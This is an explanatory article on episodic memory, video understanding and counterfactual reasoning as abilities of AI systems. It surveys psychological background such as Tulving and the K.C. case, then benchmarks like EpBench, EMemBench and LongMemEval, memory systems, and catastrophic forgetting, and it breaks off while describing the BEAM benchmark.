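# Episodic memory, video understanding and counterfactual reasoning in AI, and whether progress on them is progress toward general intelligence

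## The three abilities and why they are grouped together

Episodic memory, video understanding and counterfactual reasoning are three abilities that people use all day with little effort and that current AI systems have only in part. Episodic memory is the ability to recall a particular event and place it in time. Video understanding involves connecting what is on screen now with what happened earlier. Counterfactual reasoning means working out how a situation would have ended if one thing had gone differently. AI researchers test for these abilities partly because they are useful, for example in an assistant that needs to remember last week's meeting. They also test for them because many researchers regard them as missing pieces of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks.

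AGI has no agreed definition. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses the term for a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

### Remembering an event and knowing a fact

Most work on episodic memory starts from a distinction that the psychologist Endel Tulving drew in a 1972 book chapter. He separated episodic memory, which is memory for "personally experienced unique events", from semantic memory, which is a person's general knowledge of words, concepts and the world. In an example from a Salem Press reference article, remembering that one ate cereal this morning is episodic, while knowing that cereal is a common breakfast food is semantic. Renoult and Rugg explain in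 *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction* that semantic memory does not include how its contents were acquired. Few people, for example, remember when they learned that August has thirty-one days.

Tulving (2002), in *Episodic Memory*, described the content of episodic memories as "what", "where" and "when". He also set a stricter condition, that the person must re-experience the event with a sense of travelling back into their own past. Tests of AI cover only the what, where and when, because a score cannot show whether re-experiencing occurred. Tulving noted that even in people, the same correct answer can come from recollecting the occasion or from merely knowing that it took place. AI research therefore uses "episodic memory" in a weaker sense than his, and careful authors write "episodic-like".

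The case of K.C., a Canadian who suffered a severe head injury in a motorcycle accident at the age of thirty, is striking evidence that a person can lose one of the two kinds of memory and keep the other. After the accident he could still play chess and the organ. He knew the make and colour of a car he had once owned, and he could find his parents' summer cottage on a map of Ontario. But he could not remember any event from his life, including any at the cottage, except what had happened in the last minute or two.

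Sceptics replied that people go over facts far more often than events, so K.C. might simply have kept what he had rehearsed most. Tulving's group tested this by teaching him new material, including 64 three-word sentences such as "reporter sent review", over widely spaced sessions. He slowly learned a good part of it and retained it for weeks and months, which is hard to explain by rehearsal because he had no recollection of visiting the laboratory. Some psychologists still reject the idea of two separate systems. Tulving himself, as Renoult and Rugg stress, saw the two as interdependent from the start. For example, remembering this morning's cereal requires knowing what cereal is.

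### Video and what-ifs

Contextual video understanding is a looser term for relating what is on screen now to earlier events, people's aims and physical causes. Suppose a woman in a film pats her coat pockets and turns back towards a café. A viewer could identify the woman, the coat and the street from a single frame. But to follow the scene, the viewer must remember seeing her leave her phone on the café table two minutes earlier, infer that she wants it back, and know that a phone stays where it was left unless somebody moves it.

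The first of those requirements is episodic memory applied to images. Microsoft Research's *Visual episodic memory and use in agentic systems*, the page for a joint project with the University of Illinois, claims that AI research "almost exclusively" develops semantic memory and that episodic memory remains an open problem, especially for vision. The page promotes its own project, so "almost exclusively" may be somewhat overstated.

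A counterfactual question asks what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. The everyday example in *A Review of Functions of Speculative Thinking* is a traveller who reaches the station five minutes after the train has left and thinks that without the traffic jam she would have caught it. Compare a question that sounds similar: does leaving home earlier help people catch trains? That one is interventional. It concerns what happens in general when somebody deliberately changes something, and an experiment on a few hundred commuters would settle it. No number of commuters settles the traveller's question, because the answer turns on when she set out this morning, how long the jam held her up and whether this train ran on time. (With a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable arises from its causes, such questions get exact answers.)

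The traveller's question also shows that all three abilities concern one particular course of events, such as a specific breakfast, film or missed train. However, training a model to predict text across billions of passages mainly teaches it the patterns that recur in them, and an event that happened once to one person leaves little or no trace.

Grimaldi (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition*, builds his case on this mismatch. A physician who asks whether a patient would have survived without a treatment needs an answer about that patient. Grimaldi argues that text-only language models tend to answer from population statistics instead, and so confuse a treatment's average effect with its effect on one individual. He concedes that models often get simple counterfactual examples right, but argues that their answers are unstable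 and may change when the case is reworded, the facts are reordered or an irrelevant detail is added, even though the causes stay the same. His article is a viewpoint and he ran no experiment for it, but this claim can be tested. The claim covers text-only systems, while many leading models now also take in images and video.

### Remembering and imagining

Psychologists had their own reason for grouping memory with hypothetical thinking. In 2007, two studies, one by Donna Rose Addis and colleagues and the other by Karl Szpunar and colleagues, used brain scans to compare people remembering real events with people imagining events that might happen to them. Remembering and imagining produced comparable activity in many of the same regions, including the medial temporal lobes, which contain the hippocampus. Most of these regions belong to the default network, which is also active when people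 lie in a scanner without a particular task. *The Future of Memory* (Schacter, Addis and colleagues, 2012) reviews this work and later research.

Evidence from patients with brain damage supported the same conclusion. When Tulving asked K.C. what he might do the next day, K.C. could not answer and described his state of mind as "blank", according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Another 2007 study found that amnesic patients with hippocampal damage did badly when asked to imagine new experiences. Its first author was Hassabis, who worked in neuroscience before he co-founded DeepMind and who also co-wrote the 2012 review.

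Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis explain the overlap with their constructive episodic simulation hypothesis. On their account, people piece a memory together from stored details each time they recall it, rather than replaying it. They can also recombine details from several past experiences into a scene that never took place. Someone imagining a dinner with a new colleague, for example, might draw on a restaurant they know, a remembered face and a conversation from another evening.

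In the early scanner studies, the remembered events were all in the past and the imagined ones all in the future, a flaw that Schacter and colleagues discuss. Nobody could tell whether the overlap had to do with time or with imagination. Addis and her co-workers therefore asked people to imagine events that might have occurred in the past, and found nearly the same pattern of brain activity as for imagined future events. This result matters for counterfactuals because asking "what if I had taken the other road?" means imagining a past event.

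Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, tested how far the link between episodic memory and counterfactual reasoning extends. They gave six patients with hippocampal damage and ten healthy people a story about a man named Noel and a plane crash. Each participant had to change one event in the story and describe aloud how the day would then have gone. Every patient produced a coherent, logical and novel alternative, as the healthy participants did. The groups differed only in a detail of what they chose when picking from a list the changes that Noel would dwell on. The patients chose an average of 1.5 changes that require picturing a scene, compared with 2.7 for the healthy participants, while both groups chose an average of 3.0 of the other changes.

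Mullally and Maguire could not test counterfactuals about the patients' own lives, because the patients recalled no episodes to alter. But their result is hard to reconcile with Grimaldi's statement that people with hippocampal lesions lose the ability to construct alternative pasts, since the patients seem able to construct them for Noel. Someone with very little episodic memory can apparently reason about how a case might have gone if they have the facts in front of them, and a language model with a story in its prompt is in a similar position. The overlap in the brain is therefore a good reason to study the abilities together, but weak evidence that an AI system that improves at one will improve at the others.

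### What a released model has to work with

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Training sets the weights, and after release they normally stay fixed, whatever users tell the model. Any other information the model uses must fit in its context window, the limited amount of text, images or video it can process at one time.

Developers get around this limit in two main ways. One is retrieval, in which a program searches an outside store (a company's files, or transcripts of old conversations) and places the relevant passages in the context window. The other is to build a better harness, the software around the model that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes and runs its actions. If an assistant mentions in June a holiday that its user described in March, most likely the harness saved a note in March and put it back into the window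 in June, with no change to the model's weights.

The model somewhat resembles K.C. in having many facts, no recollection of learning them, and a short stretch of the present that holds everything recent. Unlike the model, K.C. could still learn new facts, though slowly. But a context window can hold a whole novel, and access to earlier text within it is close to lossless, as *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2026) points out, whereas human recall loses a great deal.

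### How to read a test score

A system can have access to a text and still use it poorly. Researchers test for this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Pink and colleagues built a simple one from Agatha Christie's novel *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. They showed two fifty-word passages and asked which came earlier in the book. They tested 97 people who had finished the novel within the past thirty days and two Llama 3.1 models from Meta that had the full text in their context windows.

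The task has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50% on average. People and models both stayed near this chance level when the two passages were close together in the book, but the models reached 70% or more when the passages were far apart. A score of 70% is only two fifths of the way from chance to a perfect score.

The novel is famous, so it or summaries of it may have been in the models' training data. Researchers call the presence of test material in training data contamination, and it lets a model recite an answer it should work out. A model could also put passages in order by reasoning about the plot, since the body in a detective story turns up before the detective unmasks the killer, without any memory of where the passages stood. That would be a shortcut, a way to score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. Pink and colleagues cut the novel into blocks of four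 sentences, shuffled the blocks and ran the test again. The shuffled text was not in the training data and had no plot to follow, yet the models did about as well as before, so neither contamination nor reasoning about the plot is likely to be the main explanation for their scores.

Whether putting passages in order tests episodic memory is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. Psychologists have had the same problem with human subjects. For decades they had people study lists of words and then recall them. In 1972 Tulving considered these experiments tests of episodic memory, but by 1983 he had decided he was wrong, because the experimenters had asked what was on the list and hardly ever where or when a word appeared.

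Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that top systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. Mullally and Maguire saw something similar in people, where patients and healthy participants both scored near the maximum on the main counterfactual measures and the difference between them appeared only in a finer analysis.

### The lists of missing abilities

In February 2026 Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning (learning from new experience after release and retaining it) and long-term planning (Sharma, *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*). Two months later he also named memory and reasoning in an interview, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yann LeCun,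 who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, listed understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. *Working List of Hard Problems in AI* (Manyika, last updated June 2023), from the philanthropic research programme AI2050, is longer and includes generalizability, causal reasoning, higher-level cognition and generating new knowledge.

Hassabis and LeCun both list memory, reasoning and planning as missing pieces of general intelligence. Manyika lists causal reasoning, and his "generalizability" is close to what Hassabis means by consistency, since a system that wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad but makes mistakes in elementary mathematics has failed to generalise. Manyika doesn't list memory, and none of them lists video. Video understanding is covered only indirectly, through LeCun's item on the physical world, as counterfactual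 reasoning is through Manyika's on causes. Memory therefore has the broadest support of the three abilities, and the case for the other two depends more on the argument about particular events than on agreement among the lists.

The word "lack" also covers different situations. Continual learning is absent because developers freeze the weights before release. Elementary mathematics is present but unreliable, because the same system can get a problem right and then get it wrong when it is phrased differently. The model on its own has no memory of past conversations, but the product may have plenty through retrieval and notes kept by the surrounding software. Whether such a system still lacks memory depends on whether one is judging the weights or the whole product.

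## Recalling events from a long text

A language model can keep information about an event in its context window, in an outside store that a program searches, or in its weights. *Episodic Memories Generation and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Huet, Ben Houidi and Rossi, ICLR 2025) introduced the Episodic Memory Benchmark (EpBench), which tests all three with the same book and the same questions. A language model wrote the book from a table of invented events, so that no model would have seen the text in training and the right answers would already be known.

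### How the book is built

Huet and colleagues write each EpBench event as (t, s, ent, c), where t is the time, s is the space, ent is the entities involved (usually people) and c is the content, or what happened. These are Tulving's "what", "where" and "when", with "who" added.

A program creates events by drawing from lists of 100 dates, places, people and occurrences, with a strong bias that makes some entries recur often while others appear once or never. The main book has 200 chapters but uses only 37 dates, 35 places, 34 people and 34 occurrences. A character named Carter Stewart, for example, presents research at a golf course in March 2024 and at the Metropolitan Museum of Art in September 2026. The repetition is deliberate, because a model could answer any question about a character who appeared only once by finding his name, whereas it has to find and keep apart all ten chapters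 if he appears in ten.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, wrote one chapter for each event, independently of the others. Its instructions specified where the key details went. For example, the date might appear only in the third paragraph. A program then checked that the chapter contained the date, place, name and occurrence word for word. A language model also answered yes-or-no questions about whether the chapter kept to one day, one place, one main character and one main event. No two chapters could share a date and either a place or a person, because they might contradict each other.

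The 200-chapter book, which Huet and colleagues call the long book, has 102,870 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and comes with 686 questions. Their short book has 20 chapters, about 10,000 tokens and 456 questions. They also released a 2,000-chapter version of more than a million tokens.

Huet and colleagues acknowledge that the method has drawbacks. Because each chapter stands alone, no event in the book causes a later one. The text also gives dates in full, where an ordinary narrator might write "the week after the party".

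### Questions and scoring

In each question, the model gets some details of an event as a cue and must recall another. It might get only a date and have to list everyone who took part in an event that day, or get a person and a place and have to describe what that person did there. Some questions require a character's last known location, or every date on which the character appeared, in order. For 180 of the 686 questions, no event matches because the person or the combination of details does not occur in the book. The model should then answer that there is nothing to report, and any other answer is a confabulation.

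Since many questions have several right answers, the main score is F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the items in the answer that are right. Recall is the share of the right items that the answer contains. With P for precision and R for recall,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose a model must list the places where Carter Stewart appeared, and the text gives three. An answer with two of the right places and one invented place has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 2/3, so its F1 is 0.67. An answer with one right place and nothing invented has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5. The second answer scores lower because F1 penalises omissions as well as inventions. A reader who cares mainly about inventions can look at precision separately.

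A second language model marks each answer by extracting its items and comparing them with the known list. The marking is lenient, and Huet and colleagues describe the resulting F1 as an optimistic bound.

Answers to questions about order also get a score called Kendall's tau. It is the number of pairs of items in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect order scores 1 and a reversed order −1. If a model lists three dates and swaps the last two, two pairs are right and one is wrong, so tau is 1/3. Huet and colleagues computed tau only for answers that contained all the right items.

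### What the models of 2024 scored

All the models Huet and colleagues tested date from 2024, so the scores are out of date. The table gives average F1 on the simple recall questions for the 200-chapter book, grouped by the number of events that match the cue.

| System | 0 events | 1 | 2 | 3–5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, book in context | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, book in context | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
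| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, book in context | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| o1-mini, book in context | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o, retrieval | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, retrieval | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

With the whole book in its context window, GPT-4o did well when at most one event matched the question, but its score fell to 0.60 or less when more events matched. Averaged over all the questions, it tied for first place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet using retrieval.

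Some of the scores are misleading. OpenAI's o1-mini has the best score (0.97) on questions without a matching event and by far the worst on questions with one. A model that always answered "nothing" would show the same pattern even more strongly, so the 0.97 is poor evidence that o1-mini could tell what was missing from the book. On the short book it did about as well as GPT-4o, which suggests that length was the problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low scores with the book in context are also suspect, because a known bug caused it to debate its instructions at length.

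For the last row, Huet and colleagues tried to put the book into a model's weights by fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini (training it further) on every question-and-answer pair with exactly one matching event. The 0.83 in the column for one matching event therefore measures how well the model retained answers it had already been given. It could not combine those answers when several events matched. When none matched, it made something up every time, probably in part because its training pairs contained no empty answers.

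When two events matched the cue, the four systems that used retrieval scored 0.6 to 0.7 if the cue was an occurrence but only 0.2 to 0.3 if it was a date. GPT-4o, given the whole book, scored 0.7 on both. The retrieval systems probably found the date but missed the rest of the event, because they searched for single paragraphs and a paragraph that contains the date may leave out who was there.

The systems had even more trouble with the order of events. On questions with at least two matching events, no system gave a character's latest state correctly more than 36% of the time or recalled all the items more than 18% of the time. Tau ranged from 0.33 to 1.00, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1.00 is based on only the 3% of its answers that were complete, too few to mean much.

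No one appears to have published EpBench scores for the leading models of 2026, so it is not known whether they still miss events when many match a question. *LMEB* (2026) reuses EpBench's events and questions, but it tests embedding models, which do the searching in a retrieval system. *When Memory Spans Months*, an account by the company Genies of its own benchmark for long conversations, includes spot checks on 2026 models such as Claude Fable 5 and describes recall as one of the easier things to get right.

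### Storing events instead of passages

Ordinary retrieval cuts a text into pieces and finds the pieces closest in meaning to the question. Rajesh, Holur and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Fact Retrieval* that this method suits collections of facts better than stories. In the museum chapter, a nameless visitor walks in, a clock reminds him of the date, and Carter Stewart gives his talk only later. The text never directly states that Stewart was in the museum that day. A reader works this out from the two men being in the same room.

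Their system, Generative Semantic Workspaces, does this work before anyone asks a question. It first splits the text into chunks. A component called the Operator, which is GPT-4o with a set of instructions, turns each chunk into a small graph of the people present, their roles (presenter, suspect), their current states (free, under arrest), the actions that connect them, and the time and place. The Operator also lists questions that the chunk leaves unanswered, such as when an arrested man's trial will be. A second component, the Reconciler, merges each small graph into one large graph of the text so far. It updates people's states and gives everyone in the same scene the same time and place, so Stewart's entry now includes the museum and the date.

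A program matches the names in a question to entries in the graph and produces a short summary for each match. It ranks the summaries by relevance and gives the top ones to GPT-4o, which writes the answer.

On the 200-chapter book, the workspace reached an F1 of 0.85 over all the questions, compared with 0.77 for ordinary retrieval and 0.63 for GPT-4o with the whole book in context. The gap was widest on questions with six or more matching events, where recall was 0.82 for the workspace, 0.62 for ordinary retrieval and 0.23 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's precision on these questions was still 0.81, so most of the events it listed were right, and its main failing was leaving events out. Rajesh and colleagues claim a gain of up to 20%, which is the relative improvement in recall from 0.68 for HippoRAG2, a rival system that also organises text as a graph, to 0.82 for the workspace.

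On the 2,000-chapter book, the workspace scored 0.77 and ordinary retrieval scored 0.68. The workspace also used less context. An average question on the 200-chapter book took about 3,600 tokens, compared with 8,800 for ordinary retrieval and 101,000 for the whole book. These figures exclude the tokens used to build the graph, which requires GPT-4o to process the entire text.

Ordinary retrieval accounts for about two thirds of the improvement over giving GPT-4o the whole book, and the graph accounts for the rest. The graph may be especially suited to this test, because EpBench's book is a table of people, places, dates and occurrences turned into prose, and the workspace turns the prose back into something like that table. The advantage might be smaller on a novel in which motives matter more than dates. Rajesh and colleagues themselves consider current benchmarks too narrow to test how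 roles and states change over a long story.

REMem, developed at Ohio State University and the software company Intuit (Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues, 2026), also stores events in a graph but searches it differently. Suppose Ana writes in a chat on 12 May that she started at a bakery yesterday. A language model first writes a one-sentence summary, called a gist, and converts "yesterday" to 11 May. It then extracts a fact in three parts (Ana, works at, the bakery) and attaches a start date. If Ana later says that she has left the bakery, REMem keeps both facts with their dates. The graph links gists to the people and things they mention, and to other gists with a similar meaning.

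To answer a question, a language model explores the graph in several steps with a set of search tools. When asked how many jobs Ana has had since she moved to Lisbon, it could look up the date of the move, fetch the jobs that started after it and count them. Ordinary retrieval makes only one search, which must return all the relevant passages together.

Shu and colleagues tested REMem on four question sets other than EpBench. LoCoMo and REALTALK cover conversations, while Complex-TR and Test of Time require reasoning about dates and sequences. A language model judged the answers on the first three, and Test of Time required an exact match. The scores below are percentages.

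| Test | Best ordinary retrieval | Full text in context | REMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 73.0 | 76.7 | 77.5 |
| REALTALK | 59.5 | 65.1 | 65.3 |
| Complex-TR | 80.9 | 81.6 | 89.6 |
| Test of Time | 70.3 | 79.7 | 93.1 |

REMem recalled what people said better than ordinary retrieval did, but barely better than a model given the full text. Its clear advantage was in reasoning about time, though part of that gain may come from prompting. When Shu and colleagues gave an ordinary retrieval system a prompt designed for temporal reasoning, its score on Complex-TR rose from 80.4 to 88.3, close to REMem's. The same prompt made no difference on Test of Time, so REMem's graph and its tools probably matter for that test.

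### Questions about an agent's own play

In EpBench, the model is given someone else's story as a complete document. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EMemBench*, object to this way of testing, arguing that episodic memory is a record of one's own experience and that reasoning over a long document from another source is a different ability. They therefore have an AI agent play a game for up to 200 steps and then question it about what it did.

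The games are 15 text adventures and Crafter, a survival game that the agent sees as images. While the agent plays, a program records every observation and action along with facts that the agent may never see, such as the full map. Other programs turn the record into about 80 questions and compute the answers, so no human has to write or mark anything. One question might be what the agent did four steps before it first slept, and another might be which direction the nearest lake was in at step 103. Some questions are about things that never happened, such as the step at which the agent first found a diamond in a game where it found none.

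GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, was the strongest model when the models had just the game log in context, answering 49.7% of questions correctly in the text games and 43.8% in Crafter. Li and colleagues also tried add-on memory programs. One of these, A-MEM, which keeps a network of linked notes, raised the open model Qwen3-32B from 44.9% to 51.9% in the text games, the best result there, but made almost no difference to GPT-5.1. No system scored above 34.2% on questions about patterns across the whole game, such as the longest run of moves in one direction.

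With Mem0, a memory program that condenses experience into key facts, GPT-5.1 scored 92.1% on questions about things that never happened and 8.7% on questions that require several steps of recall. This looks like o1-mini's pattern on EpBench. When a memory holds very little, the model can easily answer that there is no record of an event, and that answer is often correct.

Eleven people also played the text games and answered questions about their own runs, once from memory and once with the log open. They got 23.2% right from memory. With the log open they got 65.6%, and 71.6% when they had three minutes per question instead of one. Many of the questions, such as the exact number of items held at a given step, were designed to exceed ordinary human memory. GPT-5.1 had the log in its context window, so the fair comparison is with people who had the log open. It scored about 16 points lower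 than they did, but more than twice as high as people working from memory.

Li and colleagues also tested whether playing a game affects how well a system recalls it. They had another model, GPT-4.1, play each text game once, then asked every system questions about the same logs. GPT-5.1 did better on GPT-4.1's games than on its own when the log was in context, but worse when it used A-MEM or a similar program called LangMem. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that tests on fixed histories and tests on an agent's own history measure different aspects of memory. But the two models' games contained different events, so the result mixes the effect of having played a game with the effect of what happened in it. Swapping logs of equal length between two agents would separate these effects better.

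### How a model tracks order

Recalling a text also involves remembering the order of its events. In the order test on *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, Pink and colleagues compared readers and models on 296 pairs of passages. The smaller of the two Llama models, with 8 billion weights, did not differ significantly from the readers at any distance between passages. The larger model, with 70 billion, did better than the readers when the passages were 16,000 to 24,000 words apart.

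In the more unusual part of the study, Pink and colleagues examined the models' attention heads, components that look up earlier parts of the text and copy information from them. They gave the models a list of 60,000 random nouns and searched each head for a signal that changes steadily from the beginning of a text to the end. Random nouns have no plot, so such a signal could only reflect position. They then checked whether the same signal put passages in order in other texts, including a House of Commons transcript and shuffled versions of the novel.

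In each model, one head in particular stored a kind of time stamp while the model processed the book and retrieved it when the passage appeared again in the question. Removing this signal lowered accuracy by 10–15%, to near chance. Amplifying it in the smaller model raised accuracy by up to 9%. Few benchmarks come with such direct evidence of how a system reaches its answers, but this evidence covers only small and mid-sized open models. Pink and colleagues found similar heads in two other small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and regard that finding as preliminary.

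### Whether reading counts as remembering

People and models performed similarly on the order test, but the conditions were unequal, because the readers answered from memory while the models had the whole novel in context. Many people would say the models were looking things up, as a person does when answering with the book open. In Li and colleagues' human study, the same players' scores on the same questions rose from 23.2% to 65.6% when they could open the log, which suggests how much this difference matters.

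Pink and several co-workers had already set out a standard that helps here, in a paper arguing that episodic memory is the missing piece for language-model agents that work over long periods. *Position* (2025) lists five properties that such a memory would need:

- It stores information for the long term.
- The system can reason explicitly about what it has stored.
- A single exposure is enough to learn something.
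- Each memory concerns one particular occasion.
- Each memory includes the context of that occasion, such as when and where it took place.

Other kinds of human memory each lack at least one of these properties. The skill of riding a bicycle lasts for decades, but the rider cannot reason with it explicitly. Semantic memory also lasts, and people can reason with it, but it is not tied to a particular occasion. Working memory, which holds what a person currently has in mind, can have nearly all of these properties but does not last.

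A book in the context window is like information in working memory. The model takes it in once, can reason about it, and has each event with its surroundings, but loses the book when the session ends. By this standard, EpBench's in-context scores are evidence about four of the five properties, but not about long-term storage.

*Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order* (2024), which introduced the order test, found that models were highly accurate when the relevant text was in context but much weaker when they had met the book only in training. Huet and colleagues' fine-tuned model also had trouble recalling events from its weights. Even after going through its training pairs thirty times, it could not list several events together.

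An outside store comes closest to meeting all five conditions. An entry in REMem's graph persists after the session, is formed after only one exposure and has a date attached. But the store preserves only what a language model wrote down when the event came in, before anyone knew what the questions would be. Li and colleagues found that this kind of compression can blur the order of events. All three memory programs they tried lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on questions about time in the text games by 7 to 14 points. However, LangMem raised GPT-5.1's accuracy on the same type of question from 54.1% to 70.1%.

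The five properties address only part of Li and colleagues' objection. They describe what a context window lacks, but none of them requires that the remembered events happened to the system itself. That may not matter for an assistant that has to keep track of a client's affairs, because a colleague's dated notes would serve as well as its own. It matters more for an agent that has to learn from its mistakes. In some of the errors that Li and colleagues examined, an agent counted its attempts to chop wood as wood collected, so it had a record of what it did but had lost track of whether the attempts succeeded.

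## Remembering and learning across sessions

An agent can learn from its mistakes only if something carries over from one session to the next, and a language model on its own carries nothing over. When a session ends, the harness empties the context window, and the next session starts with the same frozen weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, points out that praise or correction during a chat does not change these weights.

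Developers have good reasons for freezing the weights. If each user's feedback changed the model, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist. Even well-meaning users would probably damage it in time, because new training tends to destroy what a network learned earlier. Researchers first saw this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still affects large models, possibly more than smaller ones.

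### Why new training destroys old knowledge

A network with only two weights can show the effect. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs. Suppose it has learned to output 1 for the input (1, 1), with both weights at 0.5. It then trains on a second example, in which the input (1, 0) should also give 1. Because x₂ is 0, the second weight doesn't affect the output, so training raises only the first weight, from 0.5 to 1. The network now gets the second example right, but its output for the first has gone from 1 to 1.5.

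Training on both examples together would have avoided this loss by finding weights of 1 and 0, which give the right answer to both. Training on the new example alone caused the loss because both examples use w₁. If the old example had used only w₂, the new training would not have changed its answer.

The human brain appears to avoid the problem by dividing learning between the hippocampus and the neocortex. The hippocampus records new events quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, so a new memory need not overwrite an old one. The neocortex adjusts its connections gradually, more like an artificial network. K.C., who slowly learned three-word sentences without recollecting any of the lessons, may have relied on the neocortex with little help from the hippocampus.

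Language models have nothing that does the job of the hippocampus. When companies retrain a model, they can mix old material in with the new, which works for the same reason as training on both examples in the two-weight network. But this is expensive because the model has to go through so much old material again. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for adjusting recipes but not for turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

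### One changed preference, three remedies

Suppose a user named Marta tells her assistant in March that she is a vegetarian. In April, while asking how to clean mussels, she mentions that she has started eating fish. In May she asks for a menu for her birthday dinner without mentioning her diet. A good menu may include fish but no meat. An assistant with no memory of the earlier conversations might suggest roast lamb.

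The simplest remedy is a longer context. The harness keeps every conversation and puts them all into the window before each new request. The model then has both of Marta's statements word for word, but must still infer that they bear on a dinner and that the April one modifies the March one. Each request takes more compute as the history grows, because the model processes all of it again. Eventually the history outgrows the window and the harness has to drop the oldest part. If it drops the March conversation and keeps the April one, the remaining text shows that Marta eats fish but gives no reason to avoid serving her lamb.

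With an outside store, a program writes notes after each session and searches them later. This approach can fail at more points. In April, the program has to recognize a change of diet from a question about mussels, then decide what to do with the March note. If it replaced "vegetarian" with "eats fish", it would suggest lamb again. If it kept both notes without dates, it would have two apparently conflicting statements. *MemBuilder* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles this step well in principle. When something changes, the system adds a new dated entry that refers to the old one, preserving both the present diet and its history.

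In May, the program has to find the right notes, even though "birthday dinner" shares no words with "vegetarian". Most systems search with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. The best of the 30 embedding models in *LMEB* scored 61.41 out of 100 for ranking relevant memories near the top. Scores on ordinary passage search predicted scores on this task poorly, and larger models did not always do better. Shen and colleagues partly avoid the search by permanently keeping a short profile of the user in the window, which is a sensible place to record the user's diet.

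The third remedy is to change the weights. After training on the March conversation, the model would be more likely to suggest vegetarian dishes, but it would suggest them to everyone who uses the same weights. Giving Marta her own LoRA weights would solve that. The April change is harder to learn because a passing remark about mussels is very little training data, and the update has to allow fish without allowing meat. The weights hold no dated entry that Marta could inspect or delete. Planning Marta's menu also requires combining two facts, which the fine-tuned model in the EpBench study did poorly.

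### Tests built from long conversations

LoCoMo is the earliest of the conversation tests on which developers of memory systems now commonly report results. To build it, Maharana, Lee and colleagues (*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, 2024) had pairs of language-model agents chat over as many as 32 sessions. Each agent had a persona and a timeline of life events, and human annotators corrected the conversations. The average conversation has 600 turns and 16,000 tokens, although the project page gives 300 turns and 9,000 tokens.

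A system must store facts about both speakers and when things happened to them. Some questions need one fact, while others need several facts, reasoning about time or outside knowledge. The adversarial questions have no answer in the conversation, and the system should decline to answer them. The original scoring uses F1 to compare each answer with a reference answer. Long context and retrieval both helped the models of the time. But according to the project page, the models were still 56% below the human level overall and 73% below the human level on reasoning about time.

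LoCoMo does not test Marta's problem, because its questions do not depend on information that a user later revises. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes handling such revisions among the five abilities it tests, using 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant. The evidence for each question is hidden among unrelated chats, in a history of about 115,000 tokens in the standard version and 1.5 million in the longer one. The simulated users reveal facts in passing, as when one asks for help with car insurance and in doing so mentions that he has bought a car. Thirty questions have a false premise, and the system should respond that it does not know. GPT-4o marks the answers, and it agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time.

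GPT-4o answered 87.0% of the questions correctly when it read only the sessions that contained the evidence, but 60.6% when it read the full 115,000 tokens. The longer context therefore lowered its accuracy by almost a third, even though all the text fit in the context window.

Wu and colleagues also tested two commercial products by hand in August 2024, using 97 questions and chat histories about a tenth as long. GPT-4o answered 91.8% of the questions correctly when given the whole history. ChatGPT, using the same model but relying on its own saved notes, answered 57.7% correctly, and an assistant called Coze answered 33.0%. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chats went on, while Coze often failed to record what users mentioned indirectly. ChatGPT did better (71.1%) with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, so a stronger model does not guarantee better notes, though 97 questions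 is a small sample.

When a test hides evidence among unrelated chats, the relevant parts may stand out. In *Beyond a Million Tokens*, Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) made this objection to earlier tests and built BEAM, a set of 100 conversations that each follow one user through a continuous story. The conversations range from 100,000 to 10 million tokens. BEAM's 2,000 questions cover ten abilities, including following preferences, updating facts, resolving contradictions and declining to answer.

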